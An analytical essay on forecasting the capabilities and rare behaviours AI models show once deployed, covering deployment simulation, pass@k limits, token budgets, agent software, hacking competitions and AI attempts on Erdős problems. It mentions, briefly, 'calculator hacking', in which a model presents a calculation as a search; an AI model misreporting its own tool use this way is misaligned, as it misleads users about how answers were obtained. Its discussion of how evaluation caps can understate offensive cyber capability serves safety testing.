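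| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

A developer could also assume that each rate will stay the same. That would have given a better forecast than the simulation for harassment and self-harm. Across all 20 behaviours, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation was better than this rule. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

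The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that conversations with GPT-5.2 were a good substitute for conversations with GPT-5.4, but the two models were fairly similar.

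Rare outcomes stay rare when conversations are replayed, so measuring them takes many replies. OpenAI says the rarest behaviours its experiments can measure occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a behaviour that rare would occur 12,500 times a day. A million simulated replies would contain about five cases, and a count of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from a third of the estimate to more than twice the estimate. A failure that happens once in 10 million replies would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of that size. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance sampling.

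### Uses that the old conversations don't contain

People rarely keep asking a model for things it can't do. If the earlier model couldn't carry out a research project, its conversations will contain few serious requests for one. Even when someone did ask, their next message may respond to the earlier model's failure, for example by requesting something simpler, and the new model then receives that simpler request.

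Suppose that a use hardly ever worked with the old model and appeared in one conversation in 50 million, but works with the new model and appears in one in 100,000. A sample of a million conversations would have a 2% chance of containing the use with the old model, and would contain about ten examples with the new one. Giving rare conversations more weight doesn't help if the sample contains none with that use. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

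The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts of unwanted behaviour. But a user may need dozens of exchanges to get the best result on a hard task.

The ChatGPT sample also left out company accounts, software that calls the model directly, the programming agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If the users who get the most from a model are concentrated in those groups, a larger sample of the remaining conversations would still miss them.

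### Assumptions about users

The three methods get their queries from different places, so their results apply to real users under different conditions.

| Method | Source of the queries | What must be true of users | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues used it | A fixed list | They send these queries in known proportions | Harmful, flattering and invented answers |
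| Sequential simulation, in RareTrap | Random tokens chosen by a formula | They write queries like the artificial ones | Overlong and repetitive answers |
| Deployment Simulation | Conversations with an earlier model | They use the new model as they used the old one | 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour |

Importance sampling can estimate how often one particular query succeeds without any assumption about users. To forecast what a whole population will get, a developer also has to know which queries people will send. Angell and colleagues made accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests into test queries and unseen ones, so both sets included versions of the same requests. Real users will also send new requests, so these results don't show how accurate a forecast for a real population would be.

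RareTrap's condition is plainly false for ordinary users. Deployment Simulation's condition seems reasonable for a small update but doubtful for a large one. A developer could combine the methods by taking queries from real conversations and using importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare replies to each. That would improve the estimates for existing uses but not reveal new uses.

### Measuring capability step by step

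None of these three projects measured how often a model succeeds at a task that is difficult for it. OpenAI notes that Deployment Simulation could measure any property of a model in use, so in principle it could track success on ordinary tasks. Importance sampling is harder to adapt because steering can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, but no comparable adjustment makes it good at something it can barely do. A stronger model could supply the solutions, but they might be ones the weaker model would almost never write, in which case the importance weights would vary too much to be useful.

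Multiplying probabilities has already been used to measure capability. Phuong and colleagues' milestone method (2024) divides a long task into steps that an AI agent must complete in order. Testers set up the situation at the start of each step, run the agent from there several times and multiply the steps' success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that the method reduces random error compared with ordinary sampling but introduces bias.

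*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) covers what a tester can conclude when an agent fails every run. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten runs at each. At 97.5% confidence, its success probability could still be as high as about 9% per step, or 6 in 100,000 for all four in a row. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the tester can be confident that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the tester can be confident of this for only 10 attempts.

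The difference is much larger at the scale of public use. By the same reasoning, if every attempt starts from scratch, 50 failures at each of the four steps (200 in total) would put the chance of any success in a million independent attempts below 5%, at 95% confidence. Testing the whole task directly would take about 58 million failures to give the same assurance. But if progress carries over between attempts, the same assurance for just a million tries at single steps would take about 2.9 million failed runs. Real users often keep their progress, for example by saving the parts of a program that work.

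These calculations assume, without testing it, that the agent is at least as likely to succeed from the testers' prepared situations as from any it reaches in use. They also assume the task can't be completed any other way. An agent that finds a shortcut past the hardest step can succeed far more often than you would expect from multiplying the rates.

Differences between users can cause an equally large error. Suppose a task has two steps, and 1% of users know enough to get the model through both, while everyone else fails at both. The average success rate at each step is 1%, so multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000, but 1 in 100 users completes the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore require the limit on each step's success probability to hold regardless of what happened earlier, including any guidance from the user. A tester can't establish this from average success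 rates alone.

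## Computation and tools available to each attempt

The estimates so far mostly take an attempt's success probability as given, but it depends on how long the attempt may run and which tools the model can use. Users can change both after release. Ten attempts of 100,000 tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of a million, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds can be very different from the chance that the single long attempt does.

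### How a long attempt recovers from mistakes

In Epoch AI's ten-step example, each step has a 50% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If the model instead detects each failed step and tries it again, it needs 20 tries on average to get through all ten steps, and an attempt with room for 30 tries succeeds 98% of the time. Three separate attempts with room for ten tries each allow the same total number of tries, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.3%.

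The table shows different ways to divide 60 tries. In the last column, each attempt also has a 50% chance of starting with an approach that can't work, and the model never reconsiders it.

| Division of the 60 tries | Chance of success if the model always recovers | Chance if half of attempts start on a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Six attempts of 10 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Four of 15 | 48% | 27% |
| Three of 20 | 93% | 65% |
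| Two of 30 | 99.95% | 74% |
| One of 60 | practically 100% | 50% |

Longer attempts are better if the model can recover from every mistake, but a few attempts of moderate length work best if it can get stuck. Extra attempts don't help a model that can't detect when a step has failed.

Extending a pass@k curve doesn't reveal these gains. A forecaster who extended the curve from attempts with 10 tries each would conclude that a 50% chance of success takes 709 attempts, but a single attempt with 20 tries has a 59% chance.

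### Tasks that a budget cap cuts off

Testers usually stop an attempt after a fixed number of tokens, steps or minutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that these caps affect long tasks most. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 211 programming tasks and 78 hacking tasks, tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

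The spread around this trend is wide. AISI's examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise more steeply than the exponent implies and are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

A model with a fixed token budget can finish short tasks but may run out of tokens on long ones. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who capped each attempt at 10 million would have seen only failures and, using the rule of three, would have calculated a low upper limit on the success probability. That limit would not have applied to users with larger budgets.

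The effect also appears on shorter hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of these tasks (about six in a suite of 71) with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Many users could afford such attempts, which cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. An attempt at a full network attack costs much more, between $3,000 and $5,000 according to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026).

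### Time horizons at different budgets

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models' horizon at 80% probability was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI had kept the cap of 2.5 million because models succeeded too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon.

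The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released in the year before the July study, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the lower budget doubled every 4.7 months, or grew about sixfold in a year. With 60% more doublings, they would grow seventeenfold. A developer who extends the low-budget trend to next year's model could therefore greatly underestimate the performance its users will get.

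Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why a larger compute budget can help. Larger tasks take more work, for an agent as for a person. An agent can also use more compute on the same task to improve its chances of success, though the returns eventually diminish. A forecast of the best result has to allow for both.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

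*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments in full. AISI tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. All six used the same simple agent software, which gives a model its instructions and tools and keeps a record of its work. When the record grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and in half of the attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was right.

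The researchers made ten attempts at each task, five with this feedback and five without, and recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first produced a correct answer. Plotting the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count gives a curve of success against budget. The table shows the average gain in success between the largest budget in common use and AISI's cap.

| Benchmark | Largest common budget | AISI's cap | Average gain |
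|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 12 public problems | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

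The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are measured from token budgets that are already large. According to AISI's July summary, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. The corresponding gain on Humanity's Last Exam, with up to 5 million tokens, was about 22%. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens would miss most of these gains.

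McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from the two hacking tests. On the shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and on TerminalBench all six were still improving at 10 million. These results therefore give only a lower limit on the performance users could get.

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and models can't check their answers to medical questions this way. Although longer attempts stopped helping, letting the models submit more answers raised the share of good ones by 14.2 percentage points. That figure counts only the best answer in each attempt. Models often followed a good answer with a worse one, so a patient who couldn't tell them apart would get much less of the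 gain.

Success rates used to level off more often as models were given more tokens. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, notes that its original time-horizon study set token limits high enough for this to happen. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau among the models of every release period, but it began at higher token counts for newer models, so a budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

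### One long attempt against ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the success rate of one attempt that used the whole budget with pass@10 for attempts that each used a tenth of it. The last column shows the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten become better at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
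| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Separate attempts help most on questions that a model can answer in one go. On tasks with tools, ten separate attempts did worse than one long attempt until each of the ten had about half a million to 3 million tokens. A developer who tests such tasks with many short attempts can therefore get a lower success rate than with one long attempt.

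The advantage of separate attempts was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did better with one long attempt, although 12 problems are too few to show this reliably. Later models show similar signs. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol put more work into larger circuits, while most open models already put a lot of work into the small ones.

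For tasks with graded results, there is a simple way to judge whether a long attempt is still worth continuing. Suppose one user makes n attempts and another makes m, all from the same continuous distribution of scores. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that it belongs to the first user are n to m. In the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, a lead of D points corresponds to odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. Therefore:

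rating gain from m attempts to n attempts = 400 × log10(n/m)

Each tenfold increase in independent attempts adds 400 points, whatever the shape of the tail. The formula therefore doesn't require estimating the tail, but it can't forecast the top score because it gives only the odds of winning, not the margin.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proved this result and used it to assess four agents on 14 graded problems. Each agent worked on each problem in five separate sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but at the largest budgets all four were gaining less than that. Once an agent's gains fell below that rate, starting again was a better use of tokens than continuing.

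On one packing puzzle, the change came at about 38 million tokens for the model Kimi K2.7. With 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat one long session by 264 points (odds of about 4.6 to 1) and beat ten short sessions by 355 points (about 7.7 to 1). The researchers suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and has increasing trouble abandoning it, as in the last column of the first table.

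When many people work separately on the same problem, they make fresh starts without coordinating. A developer can't run as many attempts in a test, but can let each one run until a fresh start would be better than continuing.

When an agent stops improving, users may also get further by working on the problem themselves. In contests of 10 to 14 days, the best human programmers improved faster as time went on, and in one contest the top ten eventually overtook the agents. The comparison used each contest's leading finishers, which favours people who improved late, and it didn't include people and agents working together.

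### Whether cheap attempts predict expensive ones

AISI's July study listed this as an open question. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues give a partial answer in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. They start from the finding that average success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget. On a single task, however, success goes from rare to common over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The average rises in a straight line because that range differs from task to task.

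In the ten-step example, doubling the budget from 15 tries to 30 raises the chance of success from 15% to 98%. Reaching 98% with independent attempts of 15 tries each would take about 24 attempts. An attempt with a small budget can therefore provide almost no evidence about a task that a somewhat larger budget would solve. Extending the straight line means assuming that each further tenfold increase in budget will make as many new tasks solvable as the last one did. The pass@k forecasts needed a similar assumption about tasks with very low success probabilities.

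Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 attempts, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. The full test made five attempts at each of 107 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, up to 1,300 times as many tokens in total. But predicting which tasks a new model would be the first to solve remained hard.

Individual attempts were also hard to forecast in later tests. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026) tested forecasts of AI research agents' progress based on the first 5% to 20% of their budgets. No forecaster, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did better than assuming that the agent's best score would not change. Scores rose in jumps separated by long flat stretches, and the models forecast gains that did not happen. Several attempts at the same task were more useful because they showed which tasks had the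 most room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for ranking tasks by room for improvement rose from 0.42 with two attempts per task to 0.63 with eight.

Liu and colleagues could not use a general curve to predict when a fresh start would become worthwhile on a particular task. They first had to measure the whole curve for the packing puzzle, which removes most of the saving.

A flat curve can also mislead if the original attempts were too short. Testers often take finished attempts and work out how many would have succeeded under a lower cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) warns that DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from a higher budget on a hacking benchmark only because its attempts had stopped at a low limit.

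Another approach is to give the model hints that make hard tasks easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* reports that a formula based on both a model's ability and the level of hints predicted benchmark scores better than one based on ability alone. The paper compared different models but not different token budgets, so it doesn't show that attempts with hints and a small token budget can replace attempts with a large budget and no hints.

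### Better tools after release

New tools and agent software can raise success at every budget without any change to the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews early examples and measures each by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with C' does without it, the gain is C'/C.

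Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, did better on factual and mathematical questions than GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Most improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and the extra training they needed typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. The figures came from other papers, and many of the gains applied only to one kind of task.

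Recent measurements differ on how much agent software affects a model's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of software repair tasks with one agent program and 34% with another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found much smaller differences among three widely used programs, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode.

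One study tested seven models and repeated many of the runs unchanged to see how much results varied by chance. On the 45 hardest repairs, changing the program used with the model altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, the same share as simply running the test again. On a larger set, the results ruled out a difference between programs of more than 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons. But OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two programs with one model and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with another. Users can pick whichever program suits a model, so a developer who tests only one program may miss a gain of that size.

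Part of the disagreement comes from poor set-ups. In an earlier study that Liu and Han describe, one program scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Time limits matter too. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that the time allowed accounted for most of the gap between agent programs on TerminalBench.

Improvements are also smaller when the existing software is good. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), AI models rewrote agent software for command-line tasks. The average normalised gain was 0.309 when they started from an empty template but 0.019 when they started from the existing program OpenCode. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the agent program Qwen Code with the same model. The share of repair tasks solved fluctuated around 30.5% with no significant upward trend, while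 tokens per task rose by more than 70%.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether better software lets a model solve new tasks or only solve the same tasks more often. On a legal benchmark, improved software raised a small model's score by 25.1 points with one attempt but by only 3.0 points with 64. Most of the gain came from tasks the model could already solve occasionally. A developer who had measured pass@64 with the old software could have estimated fairly well what was possible with the new software.

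But on one question in another benchmark, changing the software raised the model's success rate from 0% to 95%. The question took two searches to answer, and the original software used the second to repeat the first, so the model never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. With improved software that searched for the name found in the first search, the model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. Based on the original failures, the rule of three would have put the probability of success below about 2.3%.

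Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers take protective measures before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous. For a well-configured programming agent, Liu and Han's results suggest that a margin of 5 to 15 points on the average score would cover most changes of software. A margin on the average score would not, however, account for a task that a single software fault had made impossible.

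## What large groups of users have extracted

To check a forecast of the best result, we need to know what large numbers of people have obtained from models. Most of the public evidence comes from hacking competitions and unsolved problems in mathematics, because a computer can often confirm a success in both. Successes are easy to find, but it is usually hard to find out how many attempts failed.

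### Opening a test to outsiders

In March 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, invited AI entries to two hacking competitions. Contestants had to break into deliberately vulnerable software and find a hidden string of text. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) compares the AI entries with the human teams and with Palisade's own agents.

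The first competition set 20 challenges over 48 hours and offered $7,500 in bounties. Of the 403 registered teams, 158, including six AI teams, solved at least one challenge. The best AI team came 20th, in the top 5%. The second competition had 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. The best of its four AI agents came 859th, in roughly the top 10%. The table compares the three agents that entered both.

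| Agent | Solved in the first competition | Solved in the second competition |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, built by a start-up | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 |

Palisade had set the difficulty of the first competition so that React&Plan would solve about half of the challenges. React&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. But one of those four was Palisade's own second entry, an ordinary copy of Claude Code with instructions for hacking contests, so a second in-house approach did as well as the outsiders.

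In the second competition, CAI, an outside entrant, solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. That agent's software was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade had tested alone, it could have mistaken a fault in its own software for a limit of AI.

Palisade would also have had trouble picking the best outsiders in advance. It invited 14 start-ups, researchers and AI companies, and only two accepted. CAI's developers entered without an invitation and solved 19 challenges with an agent they had spent about 500 hours on. Another entrant solved as many after 17 hours of work.

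Petrov and Volkov also cite cases in which a second team got far better results from AI on an existing test. Meta had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of software attack. Google's Project Zero raised them to 100% and 76% by changing the agent software.

These results are good evidence that one organisation's first attempt can fall far short of the best result. They are weak evidence about the effect of a large population, because only six AI teams took part in the first competition and two in the second.

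### Thousands of problems and mostly unreported failures

Far more people have tried to solve the Erdős problems, the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them listed 1,217 in September 2026, including 652 unsolved ones that anyone with a chatbot can try.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, both in their early twenties, worked through batches of Erdős problems with a public model, GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote queries that made each problem seem easier. Price then gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated the process until a solution looked workable. In January 2026 they solved problem 728. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists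 and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new results up to that spring, even though the AI companies had more advanced internal models.

Only a small share of the attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a success rate of 1% to 2% in a database of AI attempts that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had built, with the successes concentrated among easier problems. Google DeepMind's systematic searches gave similar figures. According to Quanta Magazine, a DeepMind-led team examined 700 conjectures in January, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, a separate DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353.

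Even these counts depend on what qualifies as a success. Barreto and Price first announced a solution to problem 333, but Erdős had already resolved it in a 1977 paper. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported early in 2026 that AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved list since October, mostly by finding existing solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that DeepMind's nine results from May covered only seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved.

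The mathematician Terence Tao warned that people rarely publish negative results, while positive ones go viral. If people report every success but only a share r of their failures, a true success probability of p looks like this:

apparent success rate = p / (p + r × (1 - p))

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and people report every success but only one failure in 20. The success rate in the public record will then be 17%. If only 0.1% of attempts succeed, the recorded rate will be 2%. The database's figure of 1% to 2% could therefore be many times too high, depending on how many failures went unreported.

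A success rate per attempt also isn't enough to predict how many problems a crowd will solve. Because successes cluster on easier problems, a crowd would solve fewer problems than if each were equally likely to be solved.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős avoids unreported failures by fixing the problems and the number of attempts in advance. Bloom chose 68 of the conjectures open in August 2026, about a tenth, for their interest and difficulty. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, no human guidance and no internet access. To succeed, a model had to write a formal proof or disproof that the Lean proof checker accepted.

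A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then ran GPT-6 Astra again with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and it solved three more. The table combines the official and additional runs.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
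|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score of 3% therefore came from two problems that the model solved every time, rather than from a small chance of solving each of the 68. The model also solved problem 1 during the official run, but that solution didn't count because it cost more than the limit.

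GPT-6 Astra made between two and five attempts at 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, and all 172 failed. By the rule of three, its average success probability over those attempts was probably below 1.7%. For a single problem with three failures, though, the upper limit on its success probability is 63%.

An average success rate of 1% per attempt would be compatible with these failures, but how many conjectures a crowd would solve depends on how that average is spread across them. If all 56 conjectures had a 1% chance, 300 independent attempts at each would solve about 53. If one had a 56% chance and the other 55 were impossible, the same number of attempts would solve one.

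The official run of GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000, and all the model's attempts together cost more than $220,000. The three extra solutions therefore cost about $67,000 each, including repeated attempts at problems the model had already solved.

### From five solutions to seventeen

Epoch AI's online list showed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Two came from the official run and three from Epoch AI's additional attempts before September. The other twelve came in September and October. People outside Epoch AI found many of these twelve, though Epoch AI's own later runs may have produced some. The list still showed 17 solutions on 23 November, but Epoch AI updates it by hand and warns that it may not include every solution.

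The share solved rose from 3% in the official run to 25% within two months. Treating this rise as the effect of having more users would be a mistake.

Much of it came from OpenAI, which on 6 October released more than 700 papers of AI-generated mathematics, including solutions to many of the 68 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an "internal frontier model", which the public could not use at the time. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that some mathematicians questioned whether they could build on the findings without access to the model. For these solutions, the comparison is more between two models than between one tester and many users.

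The official run also required a formal proof within its budget, which can add a lot of work. In an example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page paper, but the formal version took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that AI companies spent an average of $110 of computation on solving an open problem and $940 on formalising a solution. The averages cover different sets of problems, nine for solving and 49 for formalising, and Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, a $300 limit would often be enough to find a proof but not to formalise it.

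Outsiders could also guide a model, spend more on each attempt and build their own tools. The developer Colin Snyder lists 27 proposed solutions to Erdős problems from a system he runs with GPT-5.6. It uses up to 20 copies of the model in parallel, each on its own server and with access to research papers online. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved none of the 68 problems in the official run. But the first problem on Snyder's list, number 123, isn't one of those 68, so the two results may differ partly because his problems were easier.

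To isolate the effect of population size, a tester would have to give groups of different sizes the same model, budget, tools and proof requirement.

### Four thousand problems, one model

OpenAI's October release resembles a very large controlled test more than the work of many users. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions covered about 6% of the problems attempted.

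The release includes more information about failures than most announcements do, but not enough to measure how much computation each result took once failed attempts are counted. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the model used as much on each failed problem, the total is about 32 hours per result. The true figure could be higher if failed attempts ran to a limit, or lower if they stopped early. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

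In an earlier announcement, on 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and put the cost at less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour on a social network that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. If the rumour was right and every attempt cost $2,000, OpenAI spent $100,000 per solution, including the failed attempts.

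### One mathematician and the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, stated in its current form in 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

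Alpöge's map takes a point (x, y, z) to a point with three new coordinates. Writing u for 1 + xy, they are:

first coordinate = u^3 z + y^2 u (3u + 1)

second coordinate = y + 3x u^2 z + 3x y^2 (3u + 1)

third coordinate = 2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z

The map's Jacobian determinant is -2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, -1/4), (1, -3/2, 13/2) and (-1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (-1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this by substituting the numbers. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the proof checker Lean had verified the result by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz then verified it independently with another proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

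As with formal proofs, so cheap and strict a check lets a user benefit from a very rare success.

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that Fable 5 had been available to the public for a few weeks, so any user could in principle have made the discovery. But Alpöge was far from a typical user. Roytburg describes him as having spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, for suggesting it.

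The announcement and later coverage didn't give the number of failed attempts, the queries, the budget or the amount of guidance. Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment. We also don't know how many other people had tried the same conjecture with the same model, or how many other conjectures Alpöge had tried.

The estimated probability of success depends heavily on the unknown number of attempts, and the published result would be the same whether there was one attempt or 10,000. If the counterexample came from the only attempt, the success probability was probably above 5%, but if it was the only success in 10,000 similar attempts, the best estimate is 1 in 10,000.

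About three days after the announcement, forum user SonOfLilit wrote in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* that nobody had published the model's reasoning, and described an attempt to reconstruct it. One copy of Fable received the answer and wrote a guide to finding it that didn't give it away. A second copy then followed the guide, which SonOfLilit made harder or easier as needed. A successful run shows that the model could find the map with hints from a source that already knew it, but not how often it would succeed without them.

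Binder reports that in November Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two such results from one person could mean that a few skilled users get most of the rare successes. They could also have a simpler explanation, which is that Alpöge, as an Anthropic employee, had models and perhaps budgets that other users did not. Comparing other experts with the same access would help to separate the two explanations.

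### What a record of attempts has to contain

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Tao listed four problems with the evidence on AI and mathematics: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and earlier work that a model may have drawn on. Testing a forecast of what a whole population will get requires more information, because users differ and copy each other. The table lists what a record needs and the mistake that each omission can cause.

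| Information | Mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The list of problems, fixed in advance | Counting only problems that turned out to be solvable |
| Every attempt, or a random sample of them | Overestimating the success rate |
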